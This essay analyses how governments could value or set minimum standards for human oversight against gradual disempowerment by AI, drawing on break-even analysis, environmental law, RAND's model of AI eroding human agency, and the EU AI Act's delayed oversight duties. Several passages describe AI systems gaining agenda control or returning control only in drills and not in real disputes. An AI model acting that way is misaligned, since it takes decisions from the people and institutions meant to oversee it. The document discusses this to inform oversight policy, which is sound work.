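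But the risk reductions in the table's first column are invented, because nobody has measured how much the rule would reduce the risk. If an official assumes a reduction of 0.1 points and the true figure is 0.01, the harm needed to justify the rule is ten times what she thought. Even with decades of data on banks, the models' estimates of the risk at a 10% capital ratio differed by a factor of nine, and there is no such record for AI. Checking decisions might also barely reduce the risk, because overworked reviewers may approve whatever the system proposes.

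A yearly probability may be the wrong way to describe a gradual loss, because citizens who slowly lose influence may never be able to name the year in which it happened, as they could with a bank run. An analyst could instead ask how long the rule would delay the loss. A rule that costs 0.1% of GDP a year for 30 years costs 3% of a year's GDP, ignoring discounting. If it delays the loss by one year, it is worth its cost when a year of influence is worth at least 3% of a year's GDP. This version fits the process better, but the length of the delay is just as unknown as the fall in risk.

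### Floors, ceilings and comparisons

Sunstein argues that break-even analysis works best when an agency can also give a floor or a ceiling for the missing benefit. The rule passes if the floor is above the break-even threshold and fails if the ceiling is below it. If the agency has neither, it can compare the harm with others that already have a price. For example, he suggests that a nonfatal disease or injury should not be valued more highly than a death.

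Sunstein shows how this would have helped with a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule's costs to exceed its monetised benefits by at least $200m, but went ahead because of benefits it had not priced. Many of the victims were small children, some run over by their own parents, and the cameras would also make parking easier. If easier parking were worth $30 a car, it would add $180m for 6 million cars. (Sunstein's draft has 60,000 cars, which would give only $1.8m.) Some research suggests that parents value a young child's life at $18m, twice the standard figure, and using that value would add $45m. Together these would close a gap of $200m.

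The prices and estimates discussed so far can serve the same purpose for disempowerment. The next table shows how much the oversight rule that costs 0.1% of GDP would have to reduce the yearly risk to break even, if severe disempowerment were as bad as each of four other losses. The calculations use a US GDP of about $30 trillion, about 260 million American adults and a 3% discount rate.

| Severe disempowerment is as bad as | Value in years of GDP | Fall in yearly risk needed |
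|---|---|---|
| Losing control of decisions about $20,000 a year, at the 5% premium from the lottery experiments | 0.3 | 1 in 290 |
| The output lost when a country stops being a democracy | 4 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Living without elections, at the median price in the 2026 survey | 24 | 1 in 24,000 |
| The death of everyone in the country, at $10m each | 113 | 1 in 113,000 |

A rule that lowered the risk by 1 in 200 each year would pass all four comparisons. One that lowered it by 1 in a million would fail all four, so even someone who thinks disempowerment is as bad as extinction should spend the money elsewhere, unless she also counts people not yet born. Most plausible guesses lie between these two values, where the answer depends on which comparison is used. The lowest figure could be lower still, since the $20,000 behind it is invented.

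Farber doubts that such comparisons mean much. The $9m or $10m for a life comes from wages for risky jobs, not from what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. The value of a sea otter, one of Sunstein's examples, depends on tourism, ecology and people's wish to protect animals. Farber says comparing the two is like comparing the weight of an apple with the colour of an orange. The objection applies to the table above, where one row measures lost output, another comes from a laboratory game, and two are based on what people say or earn. The table shows how far apart the figures are, but gives no reason to prefer any of them.

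### Does the method hide the judgement or expose it?

Sunstein bases his defense of break-even analysis on his argument that every budget implies a price, so he does not think moral objections to pricing rule the method out. He accepts that some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, may be beyond such trade-offs. But for most rules he wants officials to state the conditions under which the benefits would justify the costs. Others can then challenge those conditions, and the government can check them later.

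He acknowledges that without a floor, a ceiling or a useful comparison, a break-even analysis may be little more than a conclusion or a hunch. His example is a financial rule that costs up to $5bn and should make a meltdown less likely, when estimates of a meltdown's cost run from $150bn to $51 trillion. To break even, the rule must reduce the chance of a meltdown by 1 in 30 at the low estimate, which he thinks sounds high for a single rule, but by only 1 in 10,000 at the high estimate. For an official who does not know which estimate to believe, the analysis shows why the decision is hard but does not settle it.

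Sunstein also sets aside some decisions that would transform the values of the person making them, so that she cannot weigh the result by the values she has now. He calls this "opting," a term from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. He thinks governments sometimes face such choices about their basic values. Handing most decisions to AI systems could well be one. The woman who wanted $500 a year to give up managing her savings would, ten years later, have paid only $50 to take it back. A break-even threshold of $200 lies between those two prices, so the result depends on which one is used. By Sunstein's own account, then, break-even analysis may be least useful for the kind of loss considered here.

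Farber's criticism goes further, because he thinks the method can make decisions worse. A neat threshold encourages officials to ask whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed it. Suppose that the oversight rule cuts the yearly risk by 0.1 points, so the threshold is one year's GDP. An official thinks there is a 90% chance that disempowerment would be as bad as losing half a year's GDP, and a 10% chance that it would be as bad as losing 20 years' worth. The harm is probably below the threshold, so she might reject the rule. Yet the expected harm is 2.45 years' GDP, more than twice the threshold. Sunstein does ask agencies to use expected values where they can estimate them, so the formula isn't at fault here, but Farber thinks officials are likely to misuse it in this way.

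He gives reasons to expect errors in that direction. Groups of like-minded officials tend to dismiss dissent and notice evidence that supports what they already think. People also give too little weight to future losses. An agency that has approved similar projects for years without an accident may treat the risk as zero. His examples of dangers that officials failed to take seriously include airliners used as weapons, blowouts at deep-water oil wells, and a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. A slow loss of human influence, with no accident to prompt a review, seems at least as easy to overlook.

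Farber also asks why an official's sense of what dignity is worth should count for more than a bus driver's. He would prefer well-designed surveys of the public, but surveys work poorly for small probabilities, as the bird survey suggested. Legal scholars who accept the method still leave the final decision to the political process. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a post on an environmental law blog, leaves that decision to the president and his appointees, and discusses only whether analysts can help them make it.

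The prison standards support part of this criticism. Several commenters noticed how easily the draft passed the test and asked for stricter rules. The department refused, arguing that states might not carry out standards that cost more. Farber thinks break-even analysis made the refusal easier, because it frames the choice as yes or no when the useful question is how strict the rule should be. The bank table avoids this problem because it lists the result for each extra point of capital separately. An analyst could do the same for AI oversight, starting with the decisions that are hardest to reverse and adding others until the next group no longer seemed worth checking. This would require a separate estimate of risk for each group.

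An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that supports stronger regulation, calls the prison analysis gratuitous and doubts that it had any effect, since the final rule never used it to explain why the rule went no further. But Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis as long as agencies do not use it as an excuse to stop working on real estimates. His worry seems reasonable for AI. A government could easily report that a rule needs to cut the risk by 0.1 points to break even, and not research whether it does.

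### Guessing the fall in risk

Farber suggests better ways to handle an unknown probability. One is to question a wide range of experts systematically, which at least reduces the influence of a single agency's habits. Another is to take a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Suppose disempowerment would be as bad as losing five years' GDP and has a yearly risk of 0.1%, so the expected loss without a rule is 0.5% of GDP a year. A rule that requires checking AI decisions costs 0.1% of GDP a year and might remove the risk entirely or do nothing. With the rule, the expected loss, including the cost of checking, is 0.1% of GDP a year if it works and 0.6% if it does not. The rule is the better choice if the official gives the worst case less than 80% of the weight. This 80% is also a break-even figure, and the official still has to judge what weight to use.

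None of these techniques supplies the missing evidence. Two officials could agree that disempowerment would be as bad as losing five years' GDP and still disagree about the oversight rule, because one thinks it cuts the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points and the other by 0.01. The rule costs 0.1% of GDP a year, and the first official expects a benefit of 0.5% while the second expects 0.05%. Both have stated their assumptions openly, as Sunstein recommends, but neither can show that the other is wrong.

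Collecting data for longer would not help much either. Researchers can survey prisoners every year to see whether the number of victims falls by 1,671, and they could count how often people use the new toilets. But suppose AI oversight cut a country's yearly chance of disempowerment from 0.2% to 0.1%. Over 650 country-years, about as many as the Basel Committee had for its crisis counts, we would expect 1.3 cases without oversight and 0.65 with it, too few to tell whether oversight made a difference. Severe disempowerment is also permanent by definition, so a country that waited for its own case could no longer use what it had learned.

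## Can a regulator set the standard first and count the cost afterwards?

The two officials could not agree on the oversight rule because neither could show how much it lowered the risk. Governments often avoid this deadlock by choosing a goal first, through a law or a political decision, and then asking economists only for the cheapest way to reach it. Economists call the second step cost-effectiveness analysis.

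In 2010, a bank regulator could have started by deciding that a country should suffer no more than one banking crisis a century. The Basel Committee's averages pointed to a capital ratio of 11% to meet that standard, at a cost of 0.36% of GDP a year. She could then have looked for cheaper rules that met the same standard, without knowing what a crisis costs. But she would still have needed to know how capital affects the number of crises, and nobody knows how oversight affects the chance of disempowerment. A standard for AI would therefore have to be based on something officials can observe, such as whether trained people could take a decision back from an AI system.

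### Clean air at any cost?

The US Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set limits on common pollutants that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the agency tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles. Businesses and three states sued, arguing among other things that the EPA should have considered the cost. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001).

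Under the Court's reading, the EPA finds the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, lowers it to leave a margin of safety, and sets the limit there. Costs are considered afterwards. The states decide which factories and vehicles must cut their emissions, and they can choose the cheapest cuts. The EPA can also extend deadlines, within limits, and Congress can change the law if the burden is too heavy. In 1981 Congress let the EPA give steelmakers up to three more years to comply.

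The businesses were right that an expensive rule can close an industry and impoverish its workers, which damages their health too. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, called this "unquestionably true" but held that Congress had known it and dealt with it elsewhere in the Act, for instance by allowing waivers. Justice Stephen Breyer added that Congress wanted to force companies to invent cleaner technology, so any cost estimate would have been speculative. In 1970 a senator had warned that requiring a 90% cut in car emissions could destroy the car industry, but manufacturers then developed the catalytic converter. A legal minimum for human oversight might likewise encourage companies to build better tools for checking AI decisions, though that isn't guaranteed.

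Deciding where the EPA should stop is harder. Ozone and fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero, so health alone cannot justify one limit over a slightly lower one. A lower court had objected that the agency never explained how much pollution was too much. The Supreme Court answered that the law did not have to specify this, and that "requisite" means sufficient but not more than necessary. Breyer pointed out that people accept risks from football equipment that they would not accept from drinking water. The EPA therefore has to judge which risks are acceptable without considering cost.

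Critics disagree about whether this makes the limits too strict or too weak. Resources' *Clean Air*, written after the ruling, asks how disproportionate a burden society is willing to bear for a belief that clean air is priceless. Revesz (2016) argues that the limits have been weaker than a proper cost-benefit analysis would have produced. He wants such analysis to serve as a floor, so that the EPA could set stricter limits than the analysis supports but not weaker ones. Giovinazzo (2019) thinks it is impossible to ignore costs entirely, but defends the instruction as a symbol that has worked in practice.

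Revesz's floor would do little for AI oversight. In the example of human review of loans, counting output gave a loss of £90m a year, so the floor would require no review.

The cost-blind rule recently held up in court, even though the agency responsible for enforcing it no longer wanted to. In 2024 the EPA lowered the yearly limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the agency under President Trump asked a federal appeals court to strike down the new limit, arguing partly that it had been unreasonable to ignore costs. The court unanimously upheld the limit on 26 June 2026. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, notes that the EPA made its request after the case had been argued, and that granting it would have let the agency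 skip the public process for repealing a rule.

A month later, a court in California ordered the EPA to identify by 6 February 2027 the areas that breach the limit, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, from the environmental law group Earthjustice. The EPA could not drop the limit as easily as it had dropped its dollar estimates of health benefits in January, which required no change in the law.

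### A carbon price worked out backwards

British officials used to price carbon emissions by estimating the damage they would do. They raised the price by £0.27 per tonne of carbon dioxide each year because they expected later emissions to do more harm, according to the UK government's *Carbon valuation* (2013). After the Stern review, a government-commissioned study of the economics of climate change, they switched to a measure called the shadow price of carbon. Estimates of climate damage vary enormously because they depend on the discount rate and on the value the economist gives to lives and species.

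In 2008 Parliament made a long-term cut in emissions legally binding, and the following year the government reversed the calculation. Officials now ask what price on carbon would be high enough to meet the target. Here is how that works, with invented figures:

| Way of cutting emissions | Yearly cut available | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Insulating lofts | 10m tonnes | £20 |
| Replacing gas power with wind | 15m tonnes | £70 |
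| Replacing boilers with heat pumps | 15m tonnes | £160 |
| Capturing emissions from cement works | 10m tonnes | £280 |

If the target is a cut of 35m tonnes, the country needs the first two measures in full and some heat pumps. The last tonne costs £160, so the carbon price is £160. An analyst assessing a road that would add 100,000 tonnes of emissions enters a cost of £16m, because somebody else would have to install more heat pumps to make up for it. If Parliament raises the target to 45m tonnes, the country also needs cuts from cement works, the carbon price rises to £280, and the road's cost rises to £28m. None of these steps uses an estimate of the damage from climate change.

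The UK government values a tonne of emissions in 2025 at £273, in 2022 prices, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025). Analysts also test values 50% lower and higher, or about £137 and £410. The central value rises to £398 by 2050 because the cheaper ways to cut emissions run out. The government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* requires these values to be consistent with the country's climate commitments, so they change when the commitments do. After Parliament replaced its target of an 80% cut with net zero in 2019, officials raised the value for emissions in 2020 from about £70 to about £240, though part of the increase came from changes in method.

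Cost-effectiveness analysis takes the target as given, so the £273 is no evidence that the target is right. The EPA estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage, which is well below the British price. An economist who trusts that estimate could conclude that the British target is too strict, while one who thinks the estimate omits important harms could defend the target.

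The British method also needs a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted, so a cut in one place can substitute for a cut in another. Nobody has an equivalent unit for human influence, and if a court loses the ability to overrule an AI system, a hospital keeping that ability may not make up for the loss.

### The safe minimum standard

Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an economist at Berkeley, proposed a rule for irreversible losses in *Resource Conservation* (1952). He argued that once a living resource, such as a species or a soil, declines into a "critical zone", recovery becomes practically impossible. Society should therefore keep the resource above that zone, at a level he called the safe minimum standard. He expected this to cost little compared with the possible loss, provided people acted early.

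Richard Bishop added a limit in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978): society should protect the minimum unless the cost is unacceptably large. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires anyone who wants to save a species from a dam to show that the species is worth more than the dam, whereas Bishop's rule requires the dam's supporters to show that the cost of going without it is unacceptably large. He did not think economics alone could determine what cost is unacceptable, because extinction also affects people who are not yet born.

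One early argument for the rule came from game theory. It told society to compare the worst outcome of each choice and pick the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Bishop and Richard Ready showed in 1991 that this argument can point either way. Suppose a dam worth £10m would wipe out a rare plant, and a disease that the plant might cure would cost £100m:

| What nobody knows | Worst loss if the dam goes ahead | Worst loss if the plant survives | Choice |
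|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the disease will arrive (the plant would cure it) | £100m | £10m | Save the plant |
| Whether the plant contains a cure (the disease is certain) | £100m | £110m | Build the dam |

In the second case, saving the plant could mean having neither a dam nor a cure, which is the worst result. AI oversight has the same problem. An official who reasons from the worst case would insist on human checks if she were sure they would prevent disempowerment but unsure whether it was coming. If she doubted that the checks work, the same reasoning would lead her to save the money. Such doubts are widespread, so worst-case reasoning cannot justify a minimum level of oversight. The better argument for Bishop's rule is that people should not make irreversible decisions on behalf of later generations without an exceptional reason.

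The rule also assumes that a critical zone exists, and for human skills this assumption has some theoretical support. A summary from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes an economic model in which AI systems that act for people give them less reason to learn, which erodes the knowledge their community shares. In the model, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefits. The model has a tipping point because a community must keep learning to keep its knowledge above a critical threshold. It does not show where that threshold lies in any real profession.

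### The Endangered Species Act and its exemptions

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 put something close to a safe minimum standard into US law. It requires federal agencies to make sure that nothing they do, fund or authorise is likely to jeopardise a listed species. In 1978 the Supreme Court used it to stop a nearly finished dam in Tennessee that threatened a small fish called the snail darter, concluding that Congress had meant to prevent extinctions "whatever the cost".

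Congress responded within months by creating a committee of senior officials, now nicknamed the God Squad, that can grant exemptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) lists the normal conditions. The committee must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it matters to a region or the whole country. The applicant must have acted in good faith and must take steps to limit the harm.

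The committee refused to exempt the Tennessee dam but exempted one in Wyoming, as The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico* recounts. Congress overruled the refusal in 1979 with a clause in a spending bill, and the Tennessee dam went ahead. In 1992 the committee exempted logging in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived.

On 31 March 2026 the committee voted unanimously to grant its third exemption in nearly 50 years, Greene (2026) reported in *Time*. It covered oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued that environmentalists' lawsuits threatened the country's energy supply during its war with Iran, according to Brown (2026), in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*. By law, the committee "shall" grant an exemption if the defence secretary finds that national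 security requires one. It is unclear whether the normal conditions for an exemption still apply in that case, and several groups have sued.

The best recent estimate is that 51 Rice's whales remain, and government scientists found in 2025 that drilling without precautions could threaten the species' survival. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, some of which could run for decades. The companies had been producing oil while following the precautions, so the precautions had not proved impossibly expensive when the committee granted the exemption. Hegseth was concerned instead that a court might halt production later.

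Three exemptions in five decades suggest that a strict standard can hold for a long time. But the 2026 decision required only a finding by one minister, and AI rules would probably face similar pressure for exemptions, since military uses are among the most contested. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon can kill. The proposal would let commanders waive the rule and would exclude defensive systems that must react faster. Both exceptions are easy to defend, since a missile may arrive in under five seconds. The protection the rule gave would then depend on how often commanders waived it.

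### Counting who can decide

To set a minimum for human influence, a regulator needs something to count. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) look for it in social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

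Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: the distribution of decisive coalitions (broadly, which groups can settle which questions), the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. Take a grants committee that decides by majority vote:

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Size of each | Made up only of people | Made up only of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
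| 3 people | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. The last two rows show what Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the deciding group. After a second person is replaced with an AI system, people can still outvote the systems if they vote together. Replacing a third lets the systems approve a grant that both remaining people oppose. A count of human members would miss this difference because it falls by one each time.

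AI systems can also gain control of the agenda. Suppose an AI system picks a shortlist from 500 applications and five people vote on it. The table's first row still describes the vote, but no coalition of the five can fund an application that the system left out, and an auditor who counted only the votes would miss this. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the missing options.

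In the model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That also describes a human dictator, or a jury of twelve people that must be unanimous, so the number of coalitions is not enough to identify the danger. The most useful of the three measures is who belongs to the coalitions, but it counts only formal power. A person who approves whatever a system recommends still belongs to the coalition, so Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. A low override rate is ambiguous, since people would also rarely overrule a system that was rarely wrong.

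Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions where the stakes are high, as in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. Boudreaux says restoring it might fail because the AI systems would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills, and removing the systems might be too expensive and complicated. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model could affect human decision-making.

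The second of these problems is the easiest to test. A hospital could switch off its detection software for a week each year and check whether its doctors still found adenomas at the rate it had set in advance. The Polish clinics produced that kind of data by accident. The first problem has no such test, because a system might return control during a drill but not in a real dispute.

### Two rules that meet the same minimum

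Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide a million claims a year. Parliament requires it to keep at least 1,000 officials who can decide claims correctly without the system, and to test them every year to prove it. The agency considers two ways to do this. In the first, officials review every decision the system makes, which takes half an hour each. Because reviewing gives them little practice at deciding claims, each official also needs 100 hours of training a year to pass the test. In the second, officials decide a random tenth of the claims themselves, which takes two hours per claim, and each needs only 20 hours of training a year. Officials' time costs £30 an hour.

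| | Review every decision | Decide a tenth of claims unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Work on claims | 500,000 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Training | 100,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Total cost per year | £18m | £6.6m |

If officials pass the test under both rules, the agency should choose the second and save £11.4m a year. It can decide this without pricing oversight or estimating the yearly risk of disempowerment, because it only needs to know whether its staff can pass, which it can find out.

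The two rules are equally good only by Parliament's definition, though. A person looks at every claim under the first rule but at fewer than half under the second. If Parliament wants both skilled officials and a human check for anyone who asks, it can add a right of appeal to the second rule. At two hours each, 40,000 appeals a year would add £2.4m, bringing the total to £9m, still half the cost of reviewing every claim. But if Parliament thinks a person should see every claim, only the first rule does that.

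The uncertainty remains, because someone still had to guess that 1,000 trained officials were enough. A legislature that chose 50 might spend very little on a minimum that protected nobody. The RAND model includes quantities to measure but doesn't set targets for them.

### Who chooses the minimum?

The American cases favour letting the legislature decide whether costs count. Sunstein (2001), in *Regulating Risks after ATA*, notes that *Whitman* left in place earlier rulings allowing agencies to consider costs unless Congress expressly forbids it. An American law meant to protect human oversight regardless of cost would therefore have to make that clear. Breyer argued that a legislature is the right place to hear from people whom a standard hurts, since it can change the standard.

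Legislatures rarely choose the number themselves. Congress required a "requisite" standard and left the EPA to set the limit at 9 micrograms. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result in *Whitman*, wondered whether some decisions are too important for a legislature to hand over. His doubt seems to apply more strongly to disempowerment, where the decision would be about how much control elected people keep. But a parliament could hardly write a separate number for every hospital, court and power station. An agency could, but its numbers may change with its leadership, as in the dispute over fine particles. Courts held the EPA to its rule in 2026, but could not have chosen a limit themselves.

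Another possibility is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly would be useful where politicians or officials benefit from weak oversight. Its members would still need a way to combine their different views into one minimum standard. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study mathematical rules for this in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* They give three reasons for society to withhold consent from an option: too few people support it, it overrides a minority that deserves protection, or another option is decisively better.

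For the second reason, they adapt an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, under which a group can block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the population. If people who depend on benefits made up 20% of an assembly choosing among ten proposed minimums for human review, a simple majority could still pick the weakest. Under Moulin's rule, the claimants could together block at least one of the ten. The rule does not determine which ten proposals the assembly considers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) would extend public choice by applying similar methods to the many decisions developers make while building an AI system.

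All of these bodies could also face the agenda problem. If members of parliament used AI systems to draft the options for a minimum, those systems would shape the rule that limits AI. This is a reason to choose the first minimums early, while people can still write the options themselves.

### The price inside the standard

Economists object that a standard still sets a price without stating it. Sunstein's point that every budget implies a price also applies to minimum standards. A parliament that pays £2.4m for 40,000 appeals has decided that an appeal is worth at least £60 on average.

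The objection is correct, but the implied price is calculated only after the decision is made. It also doesn't measure value. If a new tool let officials decide appeals in half the time, the implied price would fall to £30, although the appeal would matter just as much to the claimant. The British carbon price likewise rose when Parliament adopted a stricter target, with no new estimate of the damage from each tonne.

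Legislators can still use the implied price to revise the standard. If appeals turned out to cost £600 each, Parliament could look for a cheaper method, accept the cost or narrow the right to appeal.

Governments seldom set a goal knowing nothing about its cost. When Parliament adopted net zero, its advisers had estimated that it would cost 1% to 2% of GDP a year by 2050. Bishop's rule also takes cost into account, by making an exception when costs are unacceptably large. But a cost estimate has less to establish when the standard comes first. If an adviser says that a minimum would cost about 0.1% of GDP, legislators can decide whether they can afford it without anyone having to show that human influence is worth more than that.

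Parliament may also revise a minimum too late. If a benefits agency lets its last trained officials go, Parliament can restore the minimum in law, but nobody will be left to meet it. A legislature could reduce this risk by making the minimum harder to lower than to raise, for example by requiring votes in two successive parliaments to lower it. That would also make it harder to correct a minimum set too high, so the case for it is strongest where the lost skills would take longest to rebuild.

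## How have AI rules handled harms without a price so far?

The European Union has set a legal minimum for human oversight of AI without putting a value on that oversight, and has since postponed the requirement. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others alone. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess credit, assist the police or keep products like medical devices safe. Companies and public bodies may use these systems only if people can oversee them.

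### Costs in euros, rights in words

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a cost estimate when it proposed the Act. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021) estimated how many hours a firm would spend on each duty and multiplied them by a typical wage in the IT sector.

| Duty | Cost per AI system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the quality of data | €2,763 | Supplier |
| Keeping records | €4,390 | Supplier |
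| Giving users information | €3,627 | Supplier |
| Making the system accurate and robust | €10,733 | Only suppliers that do not already do this |
| Human oversight | €7,764 a year | User |

The first three duties cost about €10,800. The Commission expected companies to do around a third of that work anyway, so it put the added cost at €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4% to 5% of the €170,000 it assumed an average system costs to develop. If every AI system in Europe had to comply, suppliers would pay up to €3bn in 2025. The Commission thought only 5% to 15% of systems would count as high-risk, which cut the total to €100m to €500m, plus about €100m for outside checks.

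These totals leave out human oversight, because its cost falls on whoever uses the system. The Commission estimated that cost at about a tenth of one employee's time, or about 170 hours a year. If a lender's system decides 50,000 loan applications a year, that allows 12 seconds per application. An employee might notice in that time that the system had broken down but could not review its decisions, so the Commission's estimate covers a light form of oversight.

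It put no price on the harm that the duties would prevent. It predicted less discrimination by AI systems and better records to help people challenge decisions in court. It compared its options by giving each one between zero and three plus signs.

The Commission still had to decide how much protection was enough. It thought applying the duties to all AI systems would protect people's rights much better than the status quo, and somewhat better than applying them only to high-risk systems. It rejected the wider version as disproportionate, since costs would rise from at most €500m to about €3bn with "no or only small additional benefits". In effect, it judged that the extra protection was worth less than about €2.5bn. It also argued, without relying on money values, that the burden might stop companies from making low-risk tools that help people's rights, such as software that detects bias.

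The Commission did cite a figure for one benefit. An analysis found that a common European framework for AI ethics could add €294.9bn to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030, compared with separate national rules. The Commission reasoned that such gains come from trust, because people and firms who trust AI will use more of it. Kulveit and colleagues would see the same increase in use as a risk, even if every system met the Act's requirements.

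Elsewhere the Commission ranked the right not to be discriminated against above money without doing any calculation. It considered recruitment software that would be unprofitable if its supplier had to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission wrote that if this duty drove the software off the market, respect for the right would prevail over the lost business.

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the Commission's cost figures to claim that the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI and cost the European economy more than €30bn by 2025. CEPS (2021), a research institute that had worked on the cost study behind those figures, replied that the think tank seemed to have applied the upper limit to all AI systems and ignored what companies would do anyway. Campaigners for the Act had no figure for the value of the rights it protected, so they could not exaggerate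 that value in the same way.

### What Articles 14 and 27 require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, and guard against trusting it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse what it recommends, and to stop it. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

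Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes close to the minimum standards that other laws set for clean air or endangered species, but it regulates the conditions for human oversight rather than the results. A hospital could train its staff, give them a stop button and still comply while its doctors slowly lost the ability to find adenomas without the software. Article 14 doesn't require the hospital to test them with the software switched off.

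Article 27 requires some users to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe who could be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. They must then send the result to a regulator. They do not have to express the harm in money, and the article does not set a level of harm at which they must abandon the system.

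The European Parliament added this duty during negotiations, so the Commission's 2021 estimates don't include its costs or benefits. Nobody showed that the benefits of either article exceeded its costs before it became law. Lawmakers relied instead on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU to protect dignity, privacy and equal treatment. A court can enforce these rights without knowing what they are worth, but the Charter can't be used to decide how much to spend on protecting them.

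### The delay

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package of changes to digital law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on the final text, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the original deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delayed provisions include Articles 14 and 27.

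The European Commission estimated that all its proposed changes to the AI Act, including the delay, would together save between €297.2m and €433.2m. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a headline figure of up to €5bn in savings by 2029, but that covers the whole package, including changes to data protection.

The Commission wrote one paragraph on the other side of the comparison, fundamental rights. It did not expect the proposal to change the Act's effect on them, because the same systems would face the same requirements. It did no impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, likewise describes the package as designed to keep the same standard of protection.

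There were options to compare, though. The Commission proposed to start the duties once standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they were never ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Lawmakers could also have delayed the paperwork and kept some form of human oversight on schedule. And a protection that starts 16 months late seems unlikely to have the same effect as one that starts on time.

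In some cases the gap will last longer than 16 months. Under the final text, a supplier that lawfully sold a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employer could buy recruitment software in 2028 that never had to satisfy Article 14, because the first copy went on sale in November 2027. ECNL, a civil liberties campaign group, predicts in *AI Omnibus* that suppliers of non-compliant systems will rush them to market. Many of these exemptions may not last because software changes often, but suppliers now have a reason to avoid large changes, including improvements.

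A break-even calculation shows how little the missing benefit would have to be worth to outweigh the savings. The Commission's figure of €297m to €433m comes to between 66 and 96 cents for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Even if all the savings came from the delay, it would be worthwhile only if the lost protection was worth less than that to the average person. Sunstein's warning about dividing a sum into tiny pieces applies here too. If 5 million people a year (an invented figure) faced an important decision by one of these systems, the saving would be €45 to €65 per person over the 16 months. That is still a modest price for the chance to have a person reverse a refused job or loan. The Commission could have done the same calculation.

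### Did the price decide it?

The Commission had better arguments for delay than the savings. The technical standards that tell companies how to meet the requirements were not ready, and national governments were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would check products. Companies that had to comply anyway might have paid for systems they would need to rebuild once the standards appeared. If few companies could comply properly and few authorities could enforce the rules, keeping the original date would also have protected people less than the break-even figure assumes.

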